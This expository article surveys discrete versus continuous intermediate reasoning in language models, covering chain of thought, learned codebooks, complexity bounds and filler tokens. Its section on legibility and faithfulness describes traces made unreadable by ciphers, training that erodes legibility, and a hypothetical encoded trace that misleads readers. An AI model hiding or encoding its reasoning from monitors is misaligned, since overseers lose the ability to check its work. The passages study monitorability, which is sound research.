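# Discrete intermediate steps in learned reasoning systems

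## What counts as a discrete intermediate step

A learned reasoning system is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from training on data and that answers questions requiring more than one inference. The best-known examples are large language models, neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. Such a system can answer directly, or it can first produce a worked solution in English, a few lines of code, a formula, or a string of symbols whose use it learned in training. These are all discrete intermediate representations, which are sequences of symbols from a finite set that a system produces between its input and its answer, and on which the answer can depend. An explanation written after the answer does not count, because the answer cannot depend on it. The main alternative is continuous reasoning, also called latent reasoning or, informally, neuralese, in which the network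 feeds vectors (lists of real numbers) back to itself and produces no symbols until the answer.

Any intermediate step gives the network more computation before it answers, so it takes some care to separate the effect of making the steps discrete from the effect of the extra computation. If a developer trains a system only on whether its final answers are right, there is no direct pressure on the steps to stay readable. How much the aims of correct answers and readable steps conflict in practice is an empirical question.

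The idea that reasoning consists of manipulating symbols predates language models. Its best-known form is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976. It holds that the ability to combine symbols into expressions, and to transform those expressions by rules, is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Early programs worked this way, including Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and STUDENT, which solved algebra word problems. Connectionist systems instead use networks of simple numerical units, which learn their connection strengths from data and whose internal numbers have no meaning assigned by a programmer. Since about 2012, they have been more successful than symbolic systems in most applications. Symbols then returned as something the networks themselves produce. In 2021, researchers had language models write their working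 on a "scratchpad" before answering. In 2022, a Google team introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks for a step-by-step solution, and models began to solve problems that had seemed out of their reach, as Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts. Reasoning models followed, including OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which were trained with reinforcement learning to write long workings without being asked.

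### How a language model takes one step

Most of the illustrations use one small problem. A car travels from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for 30 minutes at B, and returns at 80 km/h. The whole trip takes 4 hours. How far is it from A to B?

A language model handles this text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read or write. The table of model families in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Vocabulary size hardly depends on the size of the network. Every model in the OPT family, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens.

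Inside the network each token becomes a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds at one position and one layer is a hidden state. Everything up to this point is continuous. The discrete part comes at the end, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the arithmetic. The last hidden state h goes through a linear map, s = Wh + b, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

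p(v) = exp(s_v / T) / Σ_u exp(s_u / T)

Here v is a token, u runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the only candidates after "d =" are "120", "140" and "the", with scores 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. At T = 0.5 they are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so a lower temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token. Greedy decoding always takes that token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it would write "140" about a quarter of the time. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats the two as members of one family, with greedy decoding as the extreme case that puts all the probability on a single token.

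The system then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k rounds, M is the model together with its rule for choosing a token, and ⊕ means "append". They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who in each interval can read the board and add one word. Whatever is to survive the interval has to go on the board.

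Real systems keep hidden states from one round to the next, in a store called the key-value cache. Levy and colleagues argue that the cache only saves time, since the network could recompute all of it from the tokens. Only the tokens carry the work forward, and each carries at most 17.6 bits, because it is a choice among 201,088 possibilities. Once the system has chosen "120", later rounds have no record of the alternatives or their probabilities, such as the 26% for "140", except to the extent that the network can recompute them.

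### Input, trace and answer

Write x for the input, y for the answer, and z for the trace, meaning the intermediate steps for one problem in whatever language. When a language model writes its trace in ordinary text before the answer, the trace is a chain of thought. The probability that the system gives answer y is then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

The factor p(z|x) is the probability that the system writes trace z given x, and p(y|x,z) is the probability of answer y given both x and z. The sum runs over every possible trace. To simplify, suppose the car problem has only three. The first adds the two fractions and has probability 0.6, the second multiplies everything by 240 and has probability 0.3, and the third omits the rest at B and has probability 0.1. If they lead to the answer 120 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0, the system answers correctly with probability 0.57 + 0.27 + 0 =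 0.84.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer y to a question x, summed over reasoning traces z, from the probability that the same network gives y without a trace. The two can differ widely, and the difference measures how much the trace helps on that problem. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), splitting the task helps when going directly from x to y is harder to model than either the step from x to z or the final step to y.

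Nobody computes the full sum for a real system, because there are too many possible traces. In ordinary use, the system samples one trace, then one answer given that trace. Over many runs, the frequency of each answer approaches the probability that the full sum would give it.

The executor is whatever turns the trace into an answer, and it need not be the model. If it is a program interpreter or an equation solver, then p(y|x,z) is 1 for one answer and 0 for all others. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) works with a case of this kind, in which the answer is a fixed function of the trace and the model only has to learn p(z|x).

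### One problem in five forms

In prose, a trace for the car problem might read as follows.

> Let d be the distance in kilometres. The drive out takes d/60 hours and the drive back d/80 hours. With half an hour of rest the trip takes 4 hours, so d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4. That leaves 3.5 hours of driving. Since 1/60 + 1/80 = 7/240, we have 7d/240 = 3.5, and d = 120.

Here the model must do the arithmetic itself as it writes, and an error in one line carries into the next.

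As a Python program the trace is shorter, and an interpreter does the sums:

```python
driving = 4 - 30/60
d = driving * 60 * 80 / (60 + 80)
print(d)
```

The program prints 120.0. But whoever wrote the second line had already rearranged the equation to put d on the left, and the program doesn't show how. A program like this describes a procedure that someone must find first.

An equation for a solver leaves that work undone:

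```
unknown: d
d/60 + 1/2 + d/80 = 4
find: d
```

In *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023) had a language model write traces of roughly this type and passed the equations to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One of their examples shows how the form of a trace can affect the answer. Bob will have 13 apples left if Alice gives him 3 and then takes away half of what he has. How many does he have now? The prose trace and the Python trace both reversed the steps in the wrong order and got 32. The equations restated the story, and solving them gives the correct answer, 23. The choice of executor also mattered. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 69.4% with SymPy and 22.4% when the model had to solve its own equations. The model was Codex, which is now very old, so the size of that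 gap is weak evidence about current systems.

The fourth form is a string of learned symbols:

```
C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F
```

This string and the car problem come from an illustration in *Thinking Without Words* by Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), who added 64 new tokens, initialized with random vectors, to a model's vocabulary. They trained the model to write short sequences of these tokens in place of English. A finite set of learned symbols like this, each with its own vector, is called a codebook. No one decided what "AE" should mean. The model is again the executor, reading its own string and writing "120 km". Summing over all traces is infeasible even with this small code, because 64 symbols in sequences of 128, the longest the method allows, give about 10^231 possibilities.

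The fifth form is a row of vectors:

```
h1 = ( 0.21, -1.37,  0.08, ...)
h2 = (-0.94,  0.33,  1.52, ...)
h3 = ( 0.67, -0.05, -0.71, ...)
```

The numbers are invented, and a real vector would have hundreds or thousands of entries. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut, in which the network skips the scores and the choice of a token. Instead, it feeds its last hidden state back as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. A computer stores these numbers with finite precision, so they too come from a finite set, but calling them discrete for that reason would make the word useless, because everything in a digital machine would then qualify. The useful distinction is whether the system has to choose from a list of symbols whose size its designers fixed, with the same symbols recurring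 from problem to problem.

### Discrete, legible, faithful

Discussions of written reasoning often conflate three properties. A trace is discrete if it consists of symbols from a finite set. It is legible to the extent that a reader other than the model can follow it, and faithful to the extent that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

The learned string above is discrete but unreadable to anyone except the model. Its elements may not even be symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, which required that a symbol stand for something. Ordinary text can also become illegible. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rewrote readable traces in various obscure ways, including Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. A language model's legibility scores for the traces fell from near the maximum to half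 the maximum or less. A trace in cipher still contains every step, so Emmons and colleagues score completeness separately, as coverage. A learned code can also be made readable. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) presents one whose codebook comes from images of written reasoning, with a decoder that turns the learned symbols back into text.

Legible text can be unfaithful in more than one way. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each term depends on the earlier ones. A process that writes down the terms one by one uses 14 to get 42, but the list does not show the rule. The process can therefore use its written steps even when they leave out most of the computation. A process could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work exactly as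 well. The numerals would still be legible, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about every one.

That example is a thought experiment, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured case of a milder fault. In a solution to a competition geometry problem, a model writes two sentences saying, in nearly the same words, that it may have made an error. Du and colleagues reran the model many times from the points before and after each sentence to see how often it reached its original final answer. The first sentence made no difference. The second, which exposed a wrong sign in the coordinates of one point, raised the frequency from about 52% to about 94%. A reader of the text alone could not have told which sentence mattered. Neither sentence is false, so the result does not show that the trace is unfaithful.

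A program run by an interpreter is a partial exception. The interpreter executes only the code the model wrote, so the code is an exact record of how the answer was computed. It still does not show how the model came to write that code.

### What end-to-end optimisation asks of the trace

End-to-end optimisation means training all parts of a system together on the quality of the final output, with no separate target for the intermediate steps. In the notation above, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to raise log p(y|x) for correct answers y. By contrast, in supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the developer also supplies a trace z and trains the model to reproduce it.

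With vectors, end-to-end training is a matter of ordinary calculus. A small change in h1 makes a small change in the answer's probability, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can follow that dependence back through every step, as Hao and colleagues stress. The choice of a token breaks the chain: a small change in the scores usually leaves the same token in place, and then at some point flips it to another. Trainers therefore work with whole sampled traces. For a fixed executor, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* derives the direction of improvement as

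∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇ log p(z|x)

The update raises the probability of each trace z in proportion to p(z|x,y), the probability that z was the trace that led to the correct answer y. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x). For the three traces of the car problem, the weights are 0.68, 0.32 and 0.

The weight does not depend on what a trace means to a reader. If the model wrote the first trace with 10 added to every number, and could decode it equally well, the factor p(y|x,z) would be the same. The other factor, p(z|x), favours English because it starts out high for text that resembles the human writing the model learned from, but training then changes it. The available measurements suggest that training can make traces somewhat less legible. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on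 correctness alone lowered legibility scores by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness raised them by 1.5. These are small shifts, and the scores come from another language model. In a more conspicuous case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages within its chains of thought and still gained in performance, which Ramji and colleagues take as a sign that a model can perform well without readable traces.

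## Deciding whether a task needs intermediate steps

Intermediate steps take time and computing power, so anyone building a reasoning system first has to decide whether to use them. They don't help with some tasks, but a system can't do others reliably without them, however much it is trained. Most of the reasons for using intermediate steps apply to continuous as well as discrete reasoning.

### Serial computation

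Almost all large language models are transformers, in which each layer computes a new hidden state for every position from what the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many operations a single pass can perform in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A longer input adds positions for the network to process in parallel, but no layers. When the system appends a token and runs the network again, the new pass can start from the result of the previous one.

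Suppose five numbered cards lie in a row. Instruction a swaps the first two cards, and instruction b moves the first card to the end. For the list a, b, b, a the row changes as follows:

12345 → 21345 → 13452 → 34521 → 43521

The order of the instructions matters, so counting them isn't enough. For example, a then b gives 13452, while b then a gives 32451. A system that writes down the row after every instruction needs only the latest row and the next instruction at each step, however long the list. A system that answers at once has to process the whole list in one pass. It can save rounds by merging neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, so 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. But 10,000 take fourteen, and no fixed number of rounds of merging is enough for every list.

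Complexity theory makes the point precise by treating one pass as a circuit of logic gates, whose depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. In the class NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains all of TC0, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

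A single pass of a transformer with limited numerical precision stays within the complexity class TC0. Composing arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC1, in the sense that a TC0 solution to it would give one for every problem in NC1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine these facts in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer of fixed depth can compose sequences of rearrangements of every length in one pass, but a transformer that writes one intermediate step per rearrangement can.

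Their more general theorem is that T steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. At each step the network looks up the values of one gate's inputs, computes the gate's output, and writes it as a token. Later steps can use that value from the first layer onwards. Very short traces don't help in this way because, with two symbols and log₂ n steps, there are only n possible traces, and a constant-depth circuit can try them all in parallel.

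*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate steps. Its basic result is that a transformer with t intermediate steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer.

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
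|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) | None known where the steps help |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, and some other problems | The card problem, with 120 states |
| About n² | Everything that a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps | Whether a path of one-way links joins two points |
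| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Solving linear equations |

The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs.

The same limits apply to ordinary mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer that answers these problems directly must grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve the arithmetic with five layers and the equations with four, and its size need not grow with the input. Feng and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to how little of the work can run in parallel than to the total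 amount of calculation.

All these theorems are about what some setting of the parameters could compute as inputs grow without limit. They don't show that training finds that setting, or that practical inputs are long enough for the limit to matter. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the card problem. Without steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one number out of five. Models trained with steps did better, but they also saw more information during training. To test whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues gave other models the partial results as training targets but did not let them write the results down and read them back. At low depth, those models still did much worse than the models trained with steps.

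He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many instructions a model can follow in one pass. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. Models trained to write the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions. Models that wrote no intermediate results could follow about the first 8 instructions with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. In another test, models that wrote only every k-th result all stayed at chance. The theorems do not predict this failure, because a model that can follow eight instructions in one pass should be able to follow two. The failure probably comes from the difficulty of training.

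The same caution applies to larger models. He et al. posed the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, to the open-weight Qwen3 models. After four rotations, the largest model gave the correct orientation 62% of the time with its full chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3%. Limited depth cannot explain these failures, because a small eight-layer network can track far more than four rotations. The models did just as badly on variants that constant-depth circuits can solve, so they had apparently not learned to do such a task in one pass.

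The theorems also don't settle whether the car problem from the previous section needs intermediate steps, because the problem is too short. It takes a handful of dependent operations, and a large model has dozens of layers. If steps help there, some of the benefit must come from something other than added depth.

### Linking facts that never occur together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look to the training data to explain why intermediate steps help. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect the country directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has hardly seen.

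In terms of probability, suppose A influences C only through B. Then

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A)

If A, B and C each take the value 0 or 1, and the true probabilities are P(B=1|A=1) = 0.9, P(C=1|B=1) = 0.9 and P(C=1|B=0) = 0.1, the formula gives P(C=1|A=1) = 0.82. A model that has learned these probabilities imperfectly, as 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, gets 0.68 by going through B. If it has never seen A and C together and has no other information, its direct estimate is 0.5. Prystawski and colleagues prove that the indirect estimate is closer to the truth on average for any chain of variables in which the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. The proof assumes a learner whose estimates are pulled towards equal probabilities, as in this example.

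They then generated ten Bayes nets to test the idea on more complicated structures. A Bayes net is a set of random variables with arrows marking direct influence, and each of these had 100 two-valued variables. For each net, they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood of the net, with some left out at random. In each net, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in any sample. They tested each transformer on estimating the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other.

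The models estimated the probability of one variable given another, either directly or after generating other variables. These were the variables between the two, irrelevant variables, or variables the models chose themselves. Generating the variables between the two improved the estimates significantly, and the models' own choices worked about as well. Irrelevant variables did not help, although they gave the models just as many extra steps, so the benefit came from the content of the steps. It also depended on the training data. When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, intermediate steps made almost no difference. When samples grouped variables by the neighbourhoods of a different Bayes net, variables that appeared together had little to do with each other, and the models didn't reliably learn links they could chain.

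Combining local data with intermediate steps also reduced the amount of training data needed. This combination gave accurate estimates after about 120 million tokens, while direct estimation needed more than three times as many, even when its training data included the relevant pairs.

Two limits affect how far the result generalizes. The estimates with steps are averages over ten samples, and error was high with only a few samples because each trace commits to particular values for the intermediate variables. A system that answers from a single trace risks this error every time. The nets are also much simpler than text, where a helpful step may be a general principle rather than another fact. Still, the account explains why steps could help with a question as short as the one about France, where the number of layers isn't a limitation.

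### Extra tokens without content

Intermediate tokens might provide some of their benefit even if they meant nothing, because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with rows of dots, which they call filler tokens.

One task in "Let's Think Dot by Dot" was a version of 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A network can solve this in parallel if it is given a row of dots before the answer. At one dot it adds 75 and 22 to get 97, at another it adds a different pair, and the next layer checks whether any remaining item completes a triple. On lists of twelve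 items, a four-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which is close to chance for this task.

Filler dots are the same whatever the network computes at them, so they carry no result into a further pass. They add width to the circuit but not depth. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens therefore remains within TC0. Consistent with this, when He and colleagues replaced the written trace with filler on the rearrangement problem, their trained models' accuracy fell from 100% to chance.

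*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) compares two kinds of trace on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A written trace needs a number of steps proportional to the string's length, while a trace of dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in that length. The proof covers only transformers in which each attention head reads from a single position. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, which makes parity much easier, so the result does not apply directly to deployed models.

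Even where filler can help, it is hard to train models to use it. Pfau and colleagues got good results only after training on a mixture of dots and worked solutions whose parts could be computed in parallel. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%, the same as answering immediately. Worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach the models to use dots either, and human explanations are usually serial in this way.

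Earlier commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler on ordinary tests, but more recent models can benefit from it. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, a count such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The gain is too large to be chance, but much smaller than the gain from written reasoning. When He and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with filler in four open-weight models, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points.

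### How much current models can do without steps

A 2026 study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several partners estimated the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report testing 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

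The measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a typical person takes on tasks where the model has a 50% success rate. The people could use a calculator, pencil and paper. For each model, Ward and colleagues fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time and found the time at which the curve crossed 50%. They had measured times for only some of the questions, so they used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest, with human examples to guide it. As a second measure of difficulty, they counted the tokens that o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, used in its shortest successful attempt.

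GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Measured in tokens, it has doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. If the central trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. The trend does not depend on any single model, and it also holds for just the questions with measured human times.

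An earlier estimate for mathematics alone is similar. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. This is only partial support, because the study relied entirely on Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the problems take humans.

Progress has been faster with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that allowed written reasoning. The two trends diverge after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning rather than from what a model can do in a single pass. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ.

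A model with a three-minute horizon is wrong half the time on three-minute tasks, so a builder can't assume that every task of that length can be done without steps. Human time is also an imperfect guide to the number of dependent operations. A person may spend three minutes recalling a fact that a model retrieves at once, and the benchmarks include some questions of that kind. However, the estimate may underestimate the model's true ability, since models trained to reason before answering may do worse when forced to answer immediately simply because they were rarely trained to do so.

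### Signs that a task does not need steps

One sign that a task does not need intermediate steps is that it involves no calculation. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which combines results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, reports large gains from chain-of-thought prompting mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with steps unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. A builder can check the questions for equals signs before running anything. The study examined prompted steps, so the gains could differ for models trained to reason.

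Whether a task needs intermediate steps also depends on whether the relevant facts appear together in the training data. In the experiment with Bayes nets, direct estimates were almost perfect for strongly related pairs of variables that the model had seen together, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. By the same reasoning, a model should be able to name the capital of France without intermediate steps, since so many texts state it. Sorting messages into categories, directing requests and picking names out of a document are also good candidates for a direct answer. He and colleagues list such tasks as the intended use of Jev, a model that returns a probability for every possible answer after one pass.

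A third case is a task whose parts can run in parallel. Order doesn't matter when adding a list of numbers modulo 7, and the shallow transformers of Li and colleagues could do it without steps at moderate lengths, though they did better with steps on long lists. Training may also fail to find a constant-depth solution even when one exists. On one family of rearrangements that shallow circuits can compose perfectly, He and colleagues' models without a trace reached only 25% on lists of 128.

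Because none of these signs is certain, a builder should also compare accuracy with and without steps on a sample of the real task. The comparison is fair only if the model has been trained or prompted to answer directly, because cutting off a model that normally reasons first exaggerates the need for steps. Model size is a poor substitute for this test. In He and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, larger models solved more problems without a chain of thought, up to 33%, but the share of accuracy that depended on the chain hardly changed between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. If direct answers fall only slightly short, repeating the question in the prompt is worth trying first, since it takes far less compute than generating a long trace.

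## Choosing between discrete and continuous steps

When a task needs intermediate steps, the builder can have the network write tokens or feed vectors back to itself. Both add the depth that the theorems in the previous section require. But a system that writes tokens picks one symbol from a finite set at each step and discards the rest of the hidden state, which removes small errors and also information that a later step might have used.

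### Rounding off small errors

In the earlier example, the tokens "120", "140" and "the" had scores of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the network computes its hidden state slightly wrong, and the scores come out as 2.8, 2.1 and 0.1. Greedy decoding still picks "120", so the next pass starts from the same embedding as it would have without the error. The effect is like rounding 119.7 to 120. If the network instead fed its hidden state back as input, the error would carry into the next pass.

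*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) states each half of this comparison as a theorem. Theorem 4.7 says that a written trace always ends in the same token with or without disturbances, provided they are too small to change which token has the highest score. The proof goes token by token. The first token is unchanged, so the second pass receives the same text and produces the same second token, and so on. This is close to true by definition, because the theorem leaves out every error large enough to do harm. The theorem also assumes greedy decoding, since sampling can change the token with no error at all.

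A more informative theorem of theirs relates a model's confidence to the size of the error it can tolerate. If the top token has probability p, its score leads the next one by at least log(p / (1 − p)). This lead is at least 4.6 for p = 0.99 and at least 0.4 for p = 0.6. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the gap between the two top scores. The noise then overturns a lead of 4.6 about twice in a million steps and a lead of 0.4 about a third of the time. Rounding therefore protects the steps where the model is confident but does little for the others.

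Theorem 4.8 deals with continuous reasoning. Each step transforms the hidden state and adds independent random noise. The hidden state has d entries, and the noise in each has variance σ², so dσ² is the expected squared length of the noise that one step adds. L is the largest factor by which a step can stretch the distance between two hidden states. After M steps, the expected squared distance between the noisy state and the noise-free one is

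E‖e_M‖² = dσ² (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

For L = 1 the formula has to be read as its limit, M dσ². Zou and colleagues write an equals sign, but their proof establishes only an upper bound, since most steps may stretch distances by less than L. With dσ² = 0.01 the formula gives these values:

| L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
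| 1.1 | 0.27 | 2.1 | 97 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that error accumulates even when the steps are stable. This is misleading for L below 1, because the error levels off at dσ² / (1 − L²), which is about 0.053 here. The formula allows the error to grow exponentially only when L is above 1.

However, a small L also draws together hidden states that stand for different things. With L = 0.9, two states that start at a distance of 1 are at most 0.12 apart after 20 steps, while the noise has a typical length of 0.23. The network can then no longer distinguish them unless it reads the information again from the question. Rounding avoids this because it moves nearby states to the same symbol and keeps different symbols at a fixed distance. A continuous network could in principle learn to do the same by pulling each hidden state towards the nearest of several stable ones. Such a network would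 stretch distances near the boundaries between stable states, so its L would be above 1 and the bound would greatly overestimate its error.

### When the symbol is wrong

Discrete steps fail differently from continuous ones because a wrong token is no closer to the right one even if their scores were nearly equal. If each step has an independent 1% chance of producing a wrong token, all the steps will be correct about 82% of the time in a 20-step chain and about 37% of the time in a 100-step chain.

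Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, met this problem in formal proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. On 20 problems, their small language model reproduced about 79% of the whole numbers in a proof correctly, and a proof contained about 15 of them. If errors were independent, about 3% of the proofs would be correct, and one of the 20 passed. Because one success is weak evidence, Zhou and Li also took 2,617 correct proofs and replaced numbers in them at random, with known probabilities. In 3,570 trials, including those in which no number was replaced, about 56% of the proofs passed. If a single wrong number always made a proof fail, 53% would have passed. The small excess came from positions where a different number left the proof valid. The experiment confirms that nearly every number in such a proof matters, but it can't show that a model's own errors are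 independent, because Zhou and Li made the replacements independent by design.

A chain of thought tolerates errors better than a Lean proof because the model can correct a wrong step later, as in the geometry solution where one sentence exposed a wrong sign. The 82% figure for 20 steps is therefore too low for a model that checks its work, though it may be too high for one that builds on its own mistakes, since one wrong symbol makes another more likely.

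### What the stored hidden states carry

The proof of Theorem 4.7 assumes that each pass takes only the text as input. In a real transformer, later positions also attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, which are stored in the key-value cache. Rounding corrects only what passes through the token, so an error in a middle layer stays in the cache and can affect later positions even when the token is right. Recomputing the cache from the tokens would remove a random error of this kind but not a systematic one, because the same network would produce it again.

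Zou and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to reason either in text or in six successive vectors, then added random noise. In the written version, they added it to the last hidden state, just before the network converts that state into token scores. No later position uses that state, so the noise could have an effect only by changing the token. In the continuous version, they added noise to the vector at every step, and the noisy vector went straight into the next pass. Accuracy with written steps held steady up to a threshold and then fell sharply, while accuracy with vectors declined from the lowest noise levels onwards. The placement of the noise accounts for much of that contrast, so the experiment is not a fair test of whether written steps tolerate noise better. A fairer test would disturb the same middle layer in both systems.

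Networks that learn textbook algorithms provide better evidence for the value of rounding. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks to imitate procedures such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in a graph. After every step, each node and each edge had to be in one of a fixed number of states. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and the test graphs up to 1,600, and they report perfect test scores. In an ordinary network, the hidden states on a large graph can drift away from anything that occurred in training. A small set of states with a fixed rule for moving between them prevents this drift, and a person can check the learned rule and prove it correct for graphs of any size. But the scores cannot be credited to discreteness alone, because the networks also learned from the correct state after every step, and each node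 had to take its message from a single neighbour instead of averaging over all of them.

### A common code for separate modules

Two people with different ideas of what a cat is can still talk about cats because they share the word. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to networks whose modules send each other vectors. The method divides each vector into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook of L vectors shared by all the modules. With 15 segments, a codebook of only 30 entries allows about 10²² possible messages. The codebook is learned along with the rest of the network.

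Part of the argument made by Liu and colleagues is a bound on how far an average over n examples can be from the true average. With a shared code, the bound depends on G ln L. Without one, it depends mainly on m ln(4√(nm)), where m is the number of entries in the vector. For 10,000 examples and the sizes they use as illustrations, including vectors of 100,000 entries, the bound is about 0.05 with the code and more than 7 without. A bound of 7 guarantees nothing for a quantity between 0 and 1. However, these are upper limits, so the lack of a useful guarantee for continuous messages does not prove that they generalise badly in practice.

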